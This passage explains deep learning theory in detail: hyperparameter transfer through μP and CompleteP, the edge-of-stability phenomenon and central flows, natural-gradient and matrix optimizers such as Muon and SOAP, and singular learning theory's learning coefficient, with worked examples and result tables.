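### Lazy and feature-learning regimes

Dividing the sum in the output formula by $n$ instead of $\sqrt{n}$ produces a different limit. Each $a_i$ must then change by about 1 to raise the output by 1, however wide the layer is, so the weights move substantially and the hidden neurons adapt to the data. Researchers call training "lazy" when the weights barely move and "rich" when the network learns features.

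Lénaïc Chizat and colleagues showed in 2019 that a single finite network can train in either way. Simon and colleagues repeated the experiment by training a "student" network with 200 hidden neurons to imitate a "teacher" with three. They varied only the multiplier on the student's output. At 0.1, the student's weights grew and turned toward the teacher's three directions, but at 30 the weights hardly moved, even though the loss fell.

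Whether very wide networks learn features depends on how the theorist scales the weights as the width grows, so it was a mistake to conclude from the kernel theorem that they can't. Experiments can show which scaling better describes a given network.

### Tuning a small model to train a large one

The rich limit led to a practical recipe called the maximal update parameterization, or μP. Before training a network, engineers must choose a learning rate, the number $\eta$ that multiplies the gradient at each step. Trying many values on a large model takes too much compute, and the best value for a small model is usually wrong for a large one. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) found that the best rate for a simple image network changed roughly tenfold as its width rose from 256 to 8,192.

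The recipe is designed to make every layer learn at the same pace whatever the width. It depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, rescales gradients so that each weight changes by roughly $\eta$ per step. A hidden neuron with $n$ inputs adds up $n$ products of a weight and an input. If the changes to its weights all push this sum in the same direction, one step changes the sum by an amount proportional to $n\eta$. Going from width 256 to width 4,096 makes that change 16 times larger, so the learning rate must be 16 times smaller:

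$$\eta_{4096} = \eta_{256} \times \frac{256}{4096} = \frac{\eta_{256}}{16}$$

A learning rate of 0.0032 in the small model becomes 0.0002 in the large one. The output layer's rate also falls by a factor of 16, and its starting weights are smaller than usual. The word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words at the network's input, keep their original rate. Lowering a single rate for the whole network doesn't work well because a rate low enough to keep a very wide model's output stable is too low for its embeddings to learn much.

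Yang and colleagues tested the recipe on a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters and a width of 4,096. They tuned its settings on a model of width 256 with about 40 million parameters, which took 7% of the compute used to train the large model. The table compares the large model's scores with those of a model of the same size that they trained using GPT-3's original settings, and with OpenAI's published scores for a model about twice the size. In the LAMBADA test, models supply the last word of a passage, and in HellaSwag they choose a plausible continuation.

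| Measure | 6.7B, transferred settings | 6.7B, original settings | 13B, published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on held-out text | 1.98 | 2.03 | not given |
| LAMBADA accuracy, no examples in the prompt | 73.5% | 70.8% | 72.5% |
| LAMBADA accuracy, several examples | 74.7% | 77.1% | 81.3% |
| HellaSwag accuracy, no examples | 72.0% | 66.7% | 70.9% |

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the model with the original settings was mistakenly given a different method of encoding word positions, and the model with transferred settings needed higher-precision arithmetic to keep training from diverging. The comparison is cleaner for BERT-large, an older language model with 350 million parameters. Settings tuned on a 13-million-parameter model gave it a test loss of 1.683, compared with 1.731 for a well-tuned baseline. Training diverged when the researchers copied the small model's settings without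 the μP rules.

This is one of the best predictions in deep learning theory, because theorists had worked out μP for ordinary gradient descent in 2021, the rule gives a specific number, and the obvious alternative of copying the settings unchanged failed badly. But infinite-width theory explains only part of the success. It implies that the best learning rate eventually stops changing as width grows, but the method saves money only if this happens while the network is still much worse than the large one. Otherwise there would be no reason to train the large one. Yang and colleagues found that the rate does settle that early, and called this a theoretical puzzle.

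### From width to depth

Engineers also make models larger by adding layers. In a transformer, each layer adds a correction to a running list of numbers $h$. To keep the total under control in a model with $L$ layers, theorists multiply each correction by a power of $L$:

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + L^{-\alpha} F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

where $F_\ell$ is the calculation that layer $\ell$ performs. If the corrections point in unrelated directions, their sum grows like $\sqrt{L}$, which suggests $\alpha = 1/2$. If they point the same way, it grows like $L$, which suggests $\alpha = 1$. Greg Yang and other colleagues had argued that no value of $\alpha$ would allow settings to transfer fully between depths, but that 1/2 worked best in practice. Blake Bordelon and colleagues had found that $\alpha = 1$ allowed better learning as depth increased.

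In *Don't be lazy*, Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared the two values of $\alpha$ by training transformers with 2 to 128 layers. The best learning rate stayed the same across depths only with $\alpha = 1$. At 1.9 billion parameters, their version of this recipe, CompleteP, needed 11.8% less computation than μP for models with the most efficient proportions and 34.4% less for very deep ones with 179 layers.

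Theorists using similar limits had given conflicting advice, so experiments had to settle this dispute. Dey and colleagues explain the result by showing that with $\alpha = 1/2$, each layer of a very deep network learns only features close to its own linear approximation. Each layer is therefore lazy, even though the network as a whole is not. But their requirement that every layer avoid this was partly a response to the experiments, so the explanation is at least partly after the fact.

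### The role of weight decay

Many developers of open language models use variants of μP. However, Kosson, Welborn and colleagues argue in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) that μP works mostly for a different reason than the one theorists gave.

The recipe assumes that changes to a neuron's weights align with its inputs much better than the weights themselves do, and that this advantage grows with width. Kosson and colleagues measured both alignments while training language models with the LLaMA architecture. The assumption held only briefly before the two became about equal at every width. From then on, wide and narrow networks learn at the same pace if each step changes their weights by the same percentage, so dividing the wide network's learning rate by 16 should make it learn too slowly.

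Weight decay prevents this. This standard technique shrinks every weight by a small fraction $\eta\lambda$ at each step, where $\lambda$ is a setting that engineers choose. Eventually the shrinking balances the growth from gradient steps, and the size of each step relative to the weights settles in proportion to $\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$. If engineers divide $\eta$ by 16 and leave $\lambda$ alone, relative steps end up four times smaller in the wide network. If they also multiply $\lambda$ by 16, relative steps end up the same size in both networks. Kosson and colleagues found that learning rates transferred well with the adjusted $\lambda$ and poorly without it.

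With this adjustment, weight decay eventually cancels the effect of μP's smaller learning rate, so the steps are smaller only at the start of training. This is much like the "warmup" that engineers already use, in which the learning rate starts low and rises. Kosson and colleagues could sometimes replace μP's scaling with a stronger, roughly exponential warmup, although this was less stable at high learning rates. Lengthening the usual linear warmup did not work as well.

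The assumption fails partly because infinite-width theory treats the network as much wider than the batch of examples used in each step. In these experiments, a batch contained 1,048,576 tokens, while no layer had more than 6,144 inputs. So μP predicted a useful result in advance, but much of the training that benefits from it does not meet its assumptions.

Weight decay doesn't solve the whole problem either. Developers usually train larger models on more data, so the number of training steps grows with width, whereas μP assumes it stays fixed. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) reports that the best learning rate then falls as models get wider, even when $\eta\lambda$ stays constant. It suggests reducing weight decay in wider models, but acknowledges that no basic principle gives the right amount.

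### The edge of stability

A learning rate can also be too high for the shape of the loss. Take the simplest curved loss, $L(x) = \frac{1}{2}Sx^2$, where $S$ is the curvature. Its gradient is $Sx$, so a step of gradient descent gives

$$x_{t+1} = (1 - \eta S)\,x_t$$

With $\eta = 0.02$ and $S = 90$, each step multiplies $x$ by −0.8, so $x$ jumps from one side of the minimum to the other but gets closer to it. With $S = 110$, each step multiplies $x$ by −1.2, and the jumps grow without limit. This divergence happens when $S$ is above $2/\eta$, which is 100 in this example. In a network with many parameters, the curvature varies by direction, and sharpness here means the largest curvature in any direction.

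Textbook theory guarantees that gradient descent lowers the loss at every step as long as the sharpness stays below $2/\eta$. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) found that the sharpness usually does not stay below $2/\eta$, although that had been the natural explanation for successful training. When networks were trained with full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the training data at every step, the sharpness rose until it reached $2/\eta$ and then hovered at or just above that value. The loss moved up and down from step to step but kept falling in the long run.

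They could change the level at which the sharpness settled. When they cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 in the middle of a run, the sharpness immediately started rising again and stopped only when it reached the new threshold of 300. Momentum, a technique that carries over part of the previous step, also changes the threshold. In the quadratic calculation, the threshold becomes $(2+2\beta)/\eta$, where $\beta$ sets how much carries over. With a learning rate of 0.01, setting $\beta = 0.9$ raises the threshold from 200 to 380. For each amount of momentum they tried, the sharpness rose to the calculated threshold and stayed there.

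The quadratic calculation therefore gave the right threshold, but people wrongly concluded that training would break down above it. In practice, training kept returning to the threshold. Kernel theory did worse. In the lazy limit, the curvature barely changes during training, so the sharpness should not rise. Cohen and colleagues found that it rose less in wider networks, but in a standard image network trained with extremely small steps, it rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6.

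### Why training does not blow up

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022) explained in *Self-Stabilization* what pulls the sharpness back down. Gradient descent behaves as if it were bouncing between the walls of a valley that gets narrower and steeper in the direction of travel. Partway up a wall, the downhill direction points partly across the valley and partly back toward its wider part, where the ground at the same distance from the center is lower. Large bounces therefore push the network toward regions of lower sharpness.

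The quadratic calculation leaves this out because it treats the curvature as constant. Damian and colleagues included the next term in the approximation of the loss, which describes how the curvature changes. Let $x$ be the size of the bounce and $y$ the amount by which the sharpness exceeds $2/\eta$. In simplified form,

$$x_{t+1} \approx -(1+\eta y_t)\,x_t, \qquad y_{t+1} \approx y_t + \eta\left(\alpha - \frac{\beta x_t^2}{2}\right)$$

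where $\alpha$ is how strongly training pushes the sharpness up, and $\beta$, which here has nothing to do with momentum, is how strongly the bounces push it down. At a learning rate of 0.02 and a sharpness of 105, each bounce is 10% larger than the last. Once $x^2$ exceeds $2\alpha/\beta$, the sharpness starts to fall. When it drops below 100 the bounces shrink, and the cycle begins again. The equations are a version of the standard model of predators and prey, in which more rabbits lead to more foxes and more foxes lead to fewer rabbits.

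Damian and colleagues explained behavior that Cohen and colleagues had already reported, but their equations also predict how the loss and sharpness change during training, and these predictions matched the behavior of standard networks. The analysis covers only the case where the curvature exceeds the threshold in a single direction. In typical training, the curvature reaches the threshold in several directions, and the bounces along them interact in complicated and often chaotic ways.

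### Equations for whole training runs

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, avoided this difficulty by predicting only the smooth path around which the network bounces. When one direction is at the threshold, that path follows

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\eta\left[\nabla L(\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\, \nabla S(\theta)\right], \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{-2\,\nabla S \cdot \nabla L}{\|\nabla S\|^2}$$

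The $\nabla L$ term is ordinary gradient descent. The $\nabla S$ term is the average push toward lower sharpness, and its strength depends on $\sigma^2$, the variance of the bounces. Requiring the sharpness to stay exactly at $2/\eta$ determines $\sigma^2$, because only one value achieves this. A more general version handles any number of directions.

They tested these "central flows" on six kinds of small network, including a transformer and an LSTM, using part of CIFAR-10 and an artificial sorting task. They ran each optimizer and its equation from the same starting parameters. In most cases the two stayed close throughout training, and the equation also predicted the smoothed loss curve and the network's outputs. It accurately predicted the size of the bounces too, which, unlike the idea that the sharpness stays at $2/\eta$, did not come from earlier observations.

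The equations also helped explain RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum. RMSProp takes smaller steps where the curvature is high, so it should train faster if it can avoid those regions. When Cohen and colleagues removed the push toward lower curvature from the equation, the simulated network moved into regions of higher curvature and its loss fell more slowly. In their account, the bouncing that produces this push helps make RMSProp fast.

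The predictions get worse at high learning rates and with neurons whose response has a sharp corner, such as ReLU. They are also generally less accurate for cross-entropy, the loss that developers use for language models, than for squared error. Solving the equations takes so much computation that the researchers could test only small networks. They expect the equations to hold for larger networks because the edge of stability looks similar there. The derivation is informal, and the original equations did not cover momentum or training on small batches.

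Later work has removed some of these limits. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) derives central flows for a standard form of momentum and for Adam. *Edge Flow* (2026) adds a separate equation for the size of the bounces, so it also captures how the sharpness overshoots $2/\eta$ before settling. The central flow smooths this overshoot away. In a test on a small image network, both sets of equations matched real gradient descent.

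Nearly all practical training uses small batches, which are harder to analyze because each batch has a slightly different loss, so there is no single valley to bounce around in. Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that the sharpness does not settle at any fixed value in this kind of training. Arseniy Andreyev and Pierfrancesco Beneventano later measured the curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's own gradient and averaged the results. This "batch sharpness" settles at $2/\eta$, while the ordinary sharpness stays below it. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) offers an explanation for the gap. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) cautions that the loss can go up and down for other reasons when batches are small, so a bumpy loss curve alone does not show that a network is at the edge.

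Even for full-batch training, the equations describe what happens when the sharpness reaches the threshold but not why it rises. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) notes that earlier work assumed this rise without identifying its mechanism. The central flow also requires the gradient and curvature of the actual loss at every point along the path. It can reproduce a training run in detail, but engineers cannot use it to predict how quickly the loss will fall or what the network will learn from a description of the network and its data alone.

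## Has information geometry explained or improved training?

Central flows describe a network's path through the space of its parameters, but distance in that space can be a poor guide to how much the network's behavior changes. Moving one weight by 0.01 might change thousands of predictions, while moving another by the same amount changes none. Information geometry, which Shun-ichi Amari did much to develop in the 1980s and 1990s, measures the distance between two models by how much their outputs differ. It has led to an elegant training method that leading developers do not appear to use, and to a good way of comparing how networks learn.

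### The natural gradient

In information geometry, every setting of the parameters is a point on a curved surface, and nearby points are far apart if their output distributions differ a lot. For a small change $\delta$, the KL divergence between the old and new distributions is about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top F(\theta)\,\delta, \qquad F(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\left[\nabla \log p_\theta(y)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(y)^\top\right]$$

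where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix. A coin that lands heads with probability $p$ has only one parameter, and its Fisher information is $1/(p(1-p))$. That is 4 for a fair coin and about 101 at $p = 0.99$, so the same small change in $p$ produces about 25 times as much divergence near 0.99. This makes sense, because going from 0.99 to 0.999 makes tails ten times rarer, while going from 0.5 to 0.509 is hard to notice.

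Amari, in *Neural Learning in Structured Parameter Spaces*, looked for the step that lowers the loss most for a given distance on this surface. A small step changes the loss by about $\nabla L \cdot \delta$. Minimizing this while holding $\frac{1}{2}\delta^\top F \delta$ fixed gives $\nabla L + \lambda F\delta = 0$ for some constant $\lambda$, so the best direction is $-F^{-1}\nabla L$. The resulting rule is natural gradient descent:

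$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta\, F^{-1} \nabla L(\theta^{(t)})$$

Suppose 70% of a coin's tosses were heads and the model gives heads a probability of $p = 0.9$. The model's parameter could be $p$ or the log-odds $z = \ln(p/(1-p))$. If the loss is the average of $-\log$ probability, its slope is $(p - 0.7)/(p(1-p)) = 2.22$ with respect to $p$ and $p - 0.7 = 0.2$ with respect to $z$. The table shows how far one step with $\eta = 0.01$ moves the probability of heads.

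| | Parameter is $p$ | Parameter is $z$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | −0.022 | −0.00018 |
| Natural gradient | −0.0020 | −0.0020 |

The ordinary gradient step is over 100 times larger in one version than in the other, although both describe the same coin. The natural gradient removes this difference by dividing each slope by the Fisher information for that parameter, which is 11.1 for $p$ and 0.09 for $z$. The resulting steps match exactly only when they are infinitely small.

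### Amari's efficiency theorem

Amari also proved that natural gradient descent with a learning rate of $1/t$ is "Fisher-efficient". It uses each example once and then discards it, yet with enough examples its error is as small as that of the best method that keeps all the data. For the coin, with $x_t$ equal to 1 for heads and 0 for tails, the rule becomes

$$p_t = p_{t-1} + \frac{x_t - p_{t-1}}{t}$$

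which is just the running average of the tosses. The theorem assumes that a network of the same kind generated the data, and it describes only the last stage of learning. Amari (1998), in *Natural Gradient Works Efficiently in Learning*, suggested that the long plateaus in neural network training "might disappear or might not be so serious", which is too hedged to count for much as a prediction.

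In *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014), James Martens showed that the theorem gives less reason to prefer the natural gradient than it seems to. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent with a constant learning rate is just as fast in the long run if one averages its parameters over time. The natural gradient can still make more progress from a poor starting point in a limited number of steps, which is what engineers care about, but the efficiency theorem doesn't cover that case.

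### Making it affordable

A network with a million parameters has a Fisher matrix with a trillion entries, so nobody can invert it directly. Martens and Grosse (2015), in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*, introduced an approximation called K-FAC. The gradient for the weight from input $j$ to output $i$ of a layer is $g_i a_j$, where $a_j$ is the input and $g_i$ is the gradient at the output. Each Fisher entry is therefore an average of a product like $g_i g_k a_j a_l$. If the inputs and output gradients were statistically independent, this would split into two separate averages, giving

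$$F_{\text{layer}} \approx B \otimes A, \qquad \Delta W = -\eta\, B^{-1} (\nabla_W L)\, A^{-1}$$

where $A$ is the average of $aa^\top$, $B$ is the average of $gg^\top$, and $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, two matrices of a million entries replace one of a trillion. Martens and Grosse reported that an update costs only several times as much as an ordinary gradient and makes much more progress, so training can be much faster overall than with momentum.

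### The empirical Fisher

The Fisher matrix averages over labels drawn from the model's own predictions. Many programs use the training labels instead, which gives the "empirical Fisher":

$$\tilde F(\theta) = \sum_n \nabla \log p_\theta(y_n \mid x_n)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(y_n \mid x_n)^\top$$

*Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) showed that this seemingly minor change removes the theory's justification. For example, if a model's only parameter is its prediction of a number and the loss is half the squared error, the Fisher information is 1. When the prediction is off by 10, the gradient is 10, and a natural gradient step with $\eta = 1$ lands on the answer. The empirical Fisher is the squared gradient, 100, so its step is only 0.1. When the prediction is off by 0.1, the empirical Fisher is 0.01 and the step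 is 10. With the empirical Fisher, the steps therefore get larger as the model gets closer to the answer.

On small linear problems, Kunstner and colleagues found that the empirical Fisher worked well on one dataset but gave steps nearly opposite to the natural gradient on another. The empirical Fisher matches the true Fisher near a good solution, as its defenders argue, only if the model can represent the true distribution and has enough data for its capacity. Large networks often fit their training labels almost perfectly, in which case the empirical Fisher shrinks toward zero while the curvature generally does not. Using the empirical Fisher also saves little computation, because a single label sampled from the model's predictions gives an unbiased estimate of the true Fisher with the same amount of computation.

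This matters because Kingma and Ba, who introduced Adam, described its running average of squared gradients as an approximation to the diagonal of the Fisher matrix. Those gradients come from training labels, so Adam's success is poor evidence for information geometry. Adam also divides by the square root of the average, which prevents the runaway steps in the example but departs even further from Amari's rule. Kunstner and colleagues suggest, as a possibility to investigate, that methods like Adam work because they take smaller steps where gradients are noisy.

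### What developers use

*On MUON optimization* (Do, Dereich and Jentzen, 2026) reports that the most capable language models whose optimizers are public all use AdamW (Adam with a modified form of weight decay), Muon or a variant of Muon. Muon, which dates from 2024, is overrepresented among them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports using Muon for most of the model and AdamW for parts such as the word embeddings and output layer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5 and GLM-5 as trained with Muon.

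Muon works on whole weight matrices. Any matrix can be split into independent patterns, each with a strength called a singular value, written $M = U\Sigma V^\top$ with the strengths in $\Sigma$. Muon takes the running average of gradients for a weight matrix and replaces it with approximately $UV^\top$, which makes all the strengths equal. An exact calculation would be slow, so Muon scales the matrix down and repeats a cheap formula five times, as Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, describe:

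$$X_{k+1} = 3.4445\,X_k - 4.7750\,(X_kX_k^\top)X_k + 2.0315\,(X_kX_k^\top)^2X_k$$

Two patterns with strengths of 10 and 1 end up at about 0.70 and 0.71, so the weaker one affects the weights about as much as the stronger one.

Shampoo, an older method, sums $GG^\top$ and $G^\top G$ over the gradient matrices $G$ seen so far, giving $L$ and $R$, and uses the step $L^{-1/4} G R^{-1/4}$. If the sums contain only the current gradient, the step is exactly $UV^\top$. SOAP uses Shampoo's matrices to choose a coordinate system and runs Adam in it. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) explains that all these methods keep a few strong patterns from dominating the update.

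### Whether this is Amari's geometry

Shampoo has the same two-matrix structure as K-FAC, but it builds its matrices from gradients on training labels, so it is closer to the empirical Fisher than to the true one. The usual justification for Muon uses a different distance, which does not depend on the network's final predictions. It measures a change to a weight matrix by the most that change can stretch any input, and under this measure $-UV^\top$ is the direction of steepest descent.

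The two geometries lead to different updates. In a two-layer linear network, multiplying the first layer's weights by 10 and dividing the second's by 10 leaves every output the same. After this rescaling, a small natural gradient step changes the outputs as it did before. Muon changes each matrix by a fixed amount regardless of how large the weights are, so its step changes the outputs differently.

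Even Muon's own geometry may not explain its success. *Muon is Not That Special* (2026) replaced the equal strengths with random ones, and training went just as well. If Muon worked because $UV^\top$ is the steepest direction, the random version should have done worse. Do and colleagues proved that Muon can also fail on a very simple problem, finding the mean of skewed data. For all but a finite number of batch sizes, it never settles on the right answer. With only one parameter, Muon keeps little more than the sign of the gradient, so it loses information about how far away the outliers are. The error becomes small with large batches, which may be why people still use Muon despite this result.

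Thinking about geometry can still suggest improvements. Attention layers contain parallel parts called heads, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that Muon worked better when applied to each head's query weights separately. The idea came from viewing Muon as gradient descent with the gradient multiplied by a matrix, and that matrix should be different for each head.

### How much the new optimizers help

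Published estimates of Muon's advantage over AdamW vary widely. Muon was 1.3 times faster in an early speed contest. The developers of Kimi reported that it was 2 times faster, while another group found it only 1.1 to 1.2 times as data-efficient. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), which compared 11 optimizers, suggests that the Kimi figure may be partly due to comparing models before their learning rates had finished falling. The paper measured SOAP's speedup at 1.2 to 1.3 times for models with 300 to 520 million parameters, slightly below the 1.4 its inventors reported.

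*Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* (2026) provides newer figures. It promotes a rival optimizer, but there is no obvious reason its results would favor any of the three methods in the table.

| | AdamW | Muon | SOAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss at 124 million parameters | 3.370 | 3.313 | 3.305 |
| Loss at 350 million | 3.040 | 2.998 | 2.983 |
| Loss at 760 million | 2.847 | 2.806 | 2.791 |
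| Optimizer memory at 760 million (AdamW = 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Time per step at 760 million (AdamW = 1) | 1 | 1.15 | 2.3 |

SOAP reached the lowest loss, but Muon came close with much less overhead. Akhtar and colleagues found that the better optimizer can depend on whether the comparison uses equal data or equal training time. In their tests of small language and image models, Muon had a lower test loss than AdamW in all 20 comparisons with equal data. With equal training time, Muon still did better on images, but AdamW did better on language, by 3% to 7% in average loss over the run. Muon's updates took up more than half of the training time in their basic implementation. They caution that this doesn't apply to large models, where faster implementations reduce the updates to a much smaller share of the time.

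The gains are real, but they are not a success for Amari's theory. The methods that performed best are based on its general idea that the plain gradient uses the wrong measure of distance, but they use a different measure from the one that information geometry singles out.

### A shared path through predictions

Information geometry has been more useful for describing training. Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023), in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 in 2,296 configurations, varying the architecture, size, optimizer, regularization and starting weights. They saved each network at about 70 points during training, for 151,407 snapshots in all. Each snapshot's predictions for the 50,000 training images became a single point in a space of 450,000 dimensions. The distance between snapshots $u$ and $v$ was

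$$d(u,v) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \ln \sum_c \sqrt{p_u^n(c)\,p_v^n(c)}$$

where $N$ is the number of images and $p_u^n(c)$ is the probability that $u$ gives class $c$ for image $n$. The distance is zero when all predictions agree, and for very similar snapshots it is proportional to the square of the Fisher distance.

Three dimensions captured 76% of the "stress", a measure of how well a low-dimensional map preserves these distances, and 50 dimensions captured 98%. Three dimensions captured 63% for CIFAR-10 test images, and 84% across 792 snapshots on ImageNet, a much larger image collection. Architecture affected the path most, followed by the optimizer. A large network followed nearly the same path as a smaller one of the same type, but moved along it faster. None of the networks followed the natural gradient's path, which is the shortest path from uniform guessing to the correct labels.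 Mao and colleagues suspect this is because networks learn easy images first.

Some of this similarity is unsurprising, because nearly all the networks started close to uniform guessing and ended close to the correct labels. Mao and colleagues could reproduce much of the map from four points: the start, the correct labels, an average of snapshots from early in training, and an average of snapshots from late in training. But networks that had first memorized random labels, and so started somewhere very different, soon joined the same path. The researchers attribute the pattern to the common starting point and to structure in natural data. In their test on artificial data, however, ten dimensions captured 87% of the stress whether or not the inputs had that structure, which complicates the second explanation.

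Mao and colleagues present the result as one of several "surprising phenomena that are not predicted by existing theory", but earlier work had partly anticipated it. In 2011, two of the coauthors, Mark Transtrum and James Sethna, had described similar shapes for "sloppy" models, whose behavior depends strongly on a few combinations of parameters and hardly at all on most others. That work suggested what to look for, but it did not predict that different architectures would share a path or how many dimensions the path would need.

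### Directions that barely matter

The eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix, known as its spectrum, measure how much a network's predictions change when its parameters move in each of a set of perpendicular directions. Simple counting predicts part of the spectrum. Mao and colleagues' largest network had 43.9 million parameters, but its predictions for the training images had only 450,000 dimensions, so at least 98% of the eigenvalues on those images must be zero.

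Counting does not explain why the remaining directions are so unequal. Guy Gur-Ari, Daniel Roberts and Ethan Dyer reported in 2018 that gradients during training lie largely within the few directions where the loss curves most. When a network fits its data well, this curvature is close to the Fisher matrix. Physicists had reason to expect such a pattern from the concept of sloppiness, but the concept did not predict how many directions would matter in a given network.

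The spectrum also doesn't explain the shared path. Mao and colleagues found that the weights of networks with different random starts did not lie near any common low-dimensional subspace, even though their predictions did. The zero eigenvalues are also a problem for the natural gradient, which requires inverting the matrix, because a matrix with zero eigenvalues has no inverse. Engineers usually get around this by adding a small constant to the diagonal, which they choose by trial and error.

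## Does singular learning theory predict when a network's solution changes?

The Fisher matrix's zero eigenvalues also mean that it has no inverse. Classical statistical results about fitting models to data assume that it has one and that different parameters always give different predictions. Statisticians call a model regular if it meets both conditions and singular otherwise. Neural networks are singular, partly because rescaling their layers can change the weights without changing any output.

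In a 2009 book, Sumio Watanabe worked out how Bayesian learning behaves in singular models. In his theory, a learner can jump from one kind of solution to another as it sees more data. Researchers, many of them at an organization called Timaeus, are now testing whether the theory also describes the sudden changes in neural networks during training.

### The learning coefficient

Near its best parameters, a regular model's loss is shaped like a bowl. If the model has $d$ parameters, the volume of settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum is proportional to $\epsilon^{d/2}$. In a singular model, the volume instead behaves like

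$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\left(\ln \tfrac{1}{\epsilon}\right)^{m-1}$$

where $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient, and $c$ and $m$ are constants that matter less. The table gives $\lambda$ for three models with two parameters.

| Loss near the minimum | Shape | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
| $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ | Bowl | 1 |
| $w_1^2$ | Valley, because $w_2$ has no effect | 1/2 |
| $w_1^4$ | Valley with a flatter floor | 1/4 |

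*Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) describes $\lambda$ as the number of extra bits of precision needed to halve the remaining excess loss. A lower $\lambda$ therefore means a simpler solution. Sharpness is a cruder measure, since it can't distinguish the $w_1^4$ valley from a completely flat surface. A network can have many solutions, so researchers use the local learning coefficient, which describes the loss around one of them.

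### Trading fit against complexity

A Bayesian learner doesn't settle on one set of parameters. It spreads probability over all of them, giving more to those that fit the data well, and the result is called the posterior. The free energy of a region of parameters is the negative logarithm of the region's total weight before normalization, so the learner favors the region where it is lowest. Watanabe's formula for $n$ examples is

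$$F_n \approx n L_n(w^*) + \lambda \ln n$$

where $L_n(w^*)$ is the average loss at the region's best point. The formula leaves out smaller terms, including a constant that depends on the prior.

Suppose solution 1 has a coefficient of 10, and solution 2 has a coefficient of 50 but a loss that is lower by 0.01. Solution 2 becomes more probable once its advantage in fit, $0.01n$, exceeds its extra complexity penalty, $40 \ln n$, which happens at about 43,000 examples. With 10,000 examples, the advantage is 100 and the penalty is 368, so solution 1 is far more probable. With 100,000 examples, the figures are 1,000 and 461, and solution 2 is far more probable. The change is abrupt, with the odds going from even at the crossing point to about 90 to 1 in favor of solution 2 just 500 examples later.

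If two solutions have the same loss, the formula increasingly favors the one with the lower coefficient as the amount of data grows. Watanabe proved the formula under technical conditions in the limit of unlimited data, so it does not guarantee an exact switching point at any finite $n$. Here $n$ is the number of examples, not training steps.

### A switch at about 600 examples

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) checked the formula on a network small enough to analyze exactly. The network compresses six features into two numbers and is trained to reconstruct the features from them. Each feature corresponds to an arrow in a plane, and the important solutions arrange the arrows into regular polygons. A pentagon leaves out one feature and has a coefficient of 7 and a loss of 0.06874. A hexagon represents all six features,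 which pins down three more parameters, and has a coefficient of 8.5 and a loss of 0.04819.

The prior favors small weights, which adds about 2.75 to the cost of the hexagon. The switch should therefore happen when

$$0.02055\,n = 1.5 \ln n + 2.75$$

which gives 601 examples. Chen and colleagues then sampled from the posterior, using ten datasets of each size. The samples changed from mostly pentagons to mostly hexagons at between 600 and 700 examples.

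This is the theory's best quantitative result. The coefficients and losses came from mathematics rather than fitting the samples. But the agreement depends on the prior term, and without it the answer would be about 445. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the constant terms in the formula are not well understood, and they included only the part they could approximate.

### Estimating the coefficient

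Mathematicians have exact coefficients for deep linear networks and a few other models. For networks with one nonlinear hidden layer they often have only upper limits, and *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) notes that an earlier limit was far from the known value in some cases. For larger networks, researchers use an estimator that Edmund Lau and colleagues introduced in 2023. It starts at the trained parameters $w^*$ and takes many small steps that combine gradient descent, random noise and a pull back toward $w^*$. The estimate is

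$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)] - L_n(w^*)\right)$$

where $\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)]$ is the average loss along the way and $\beta$ sets how strongly the sampler prefers low loss. If a parameter has a loss of $w^2/2$ and the pull is weak, the sampler's average excess loss is $1/(2n\beta)$, so this parameter adds 1/2 to the estimate. A parameter that has no effect on the loss adds nothing.

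The estimated coefficient depends on $\beta$, the step size and the strength of the pull. With their standard settings, Chen and colleagues got negative estimates for some very simple polygons, even though a true coefficient can't be negative. The estimates still put the polygons in the right order. One remedy is to tune the sampler on networks whose true coefficients are known, and *From Global to Local* (2025) provides a benchmark for this. But settings that work for a linear network may not work for a transformer.

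Chen and colleagues used the estimator to track their toy network during gradient descent. The loss fell in steps, with plateaus near the polygons they had already classified, and the estimated coefficient rose at each drop. But the network never switched from a pentagon to a hexagon, though the formula had accurately predicted when this change would occur in Bayesian learning. They suggest that gradient descent may be very unlikely to move between some solutions.

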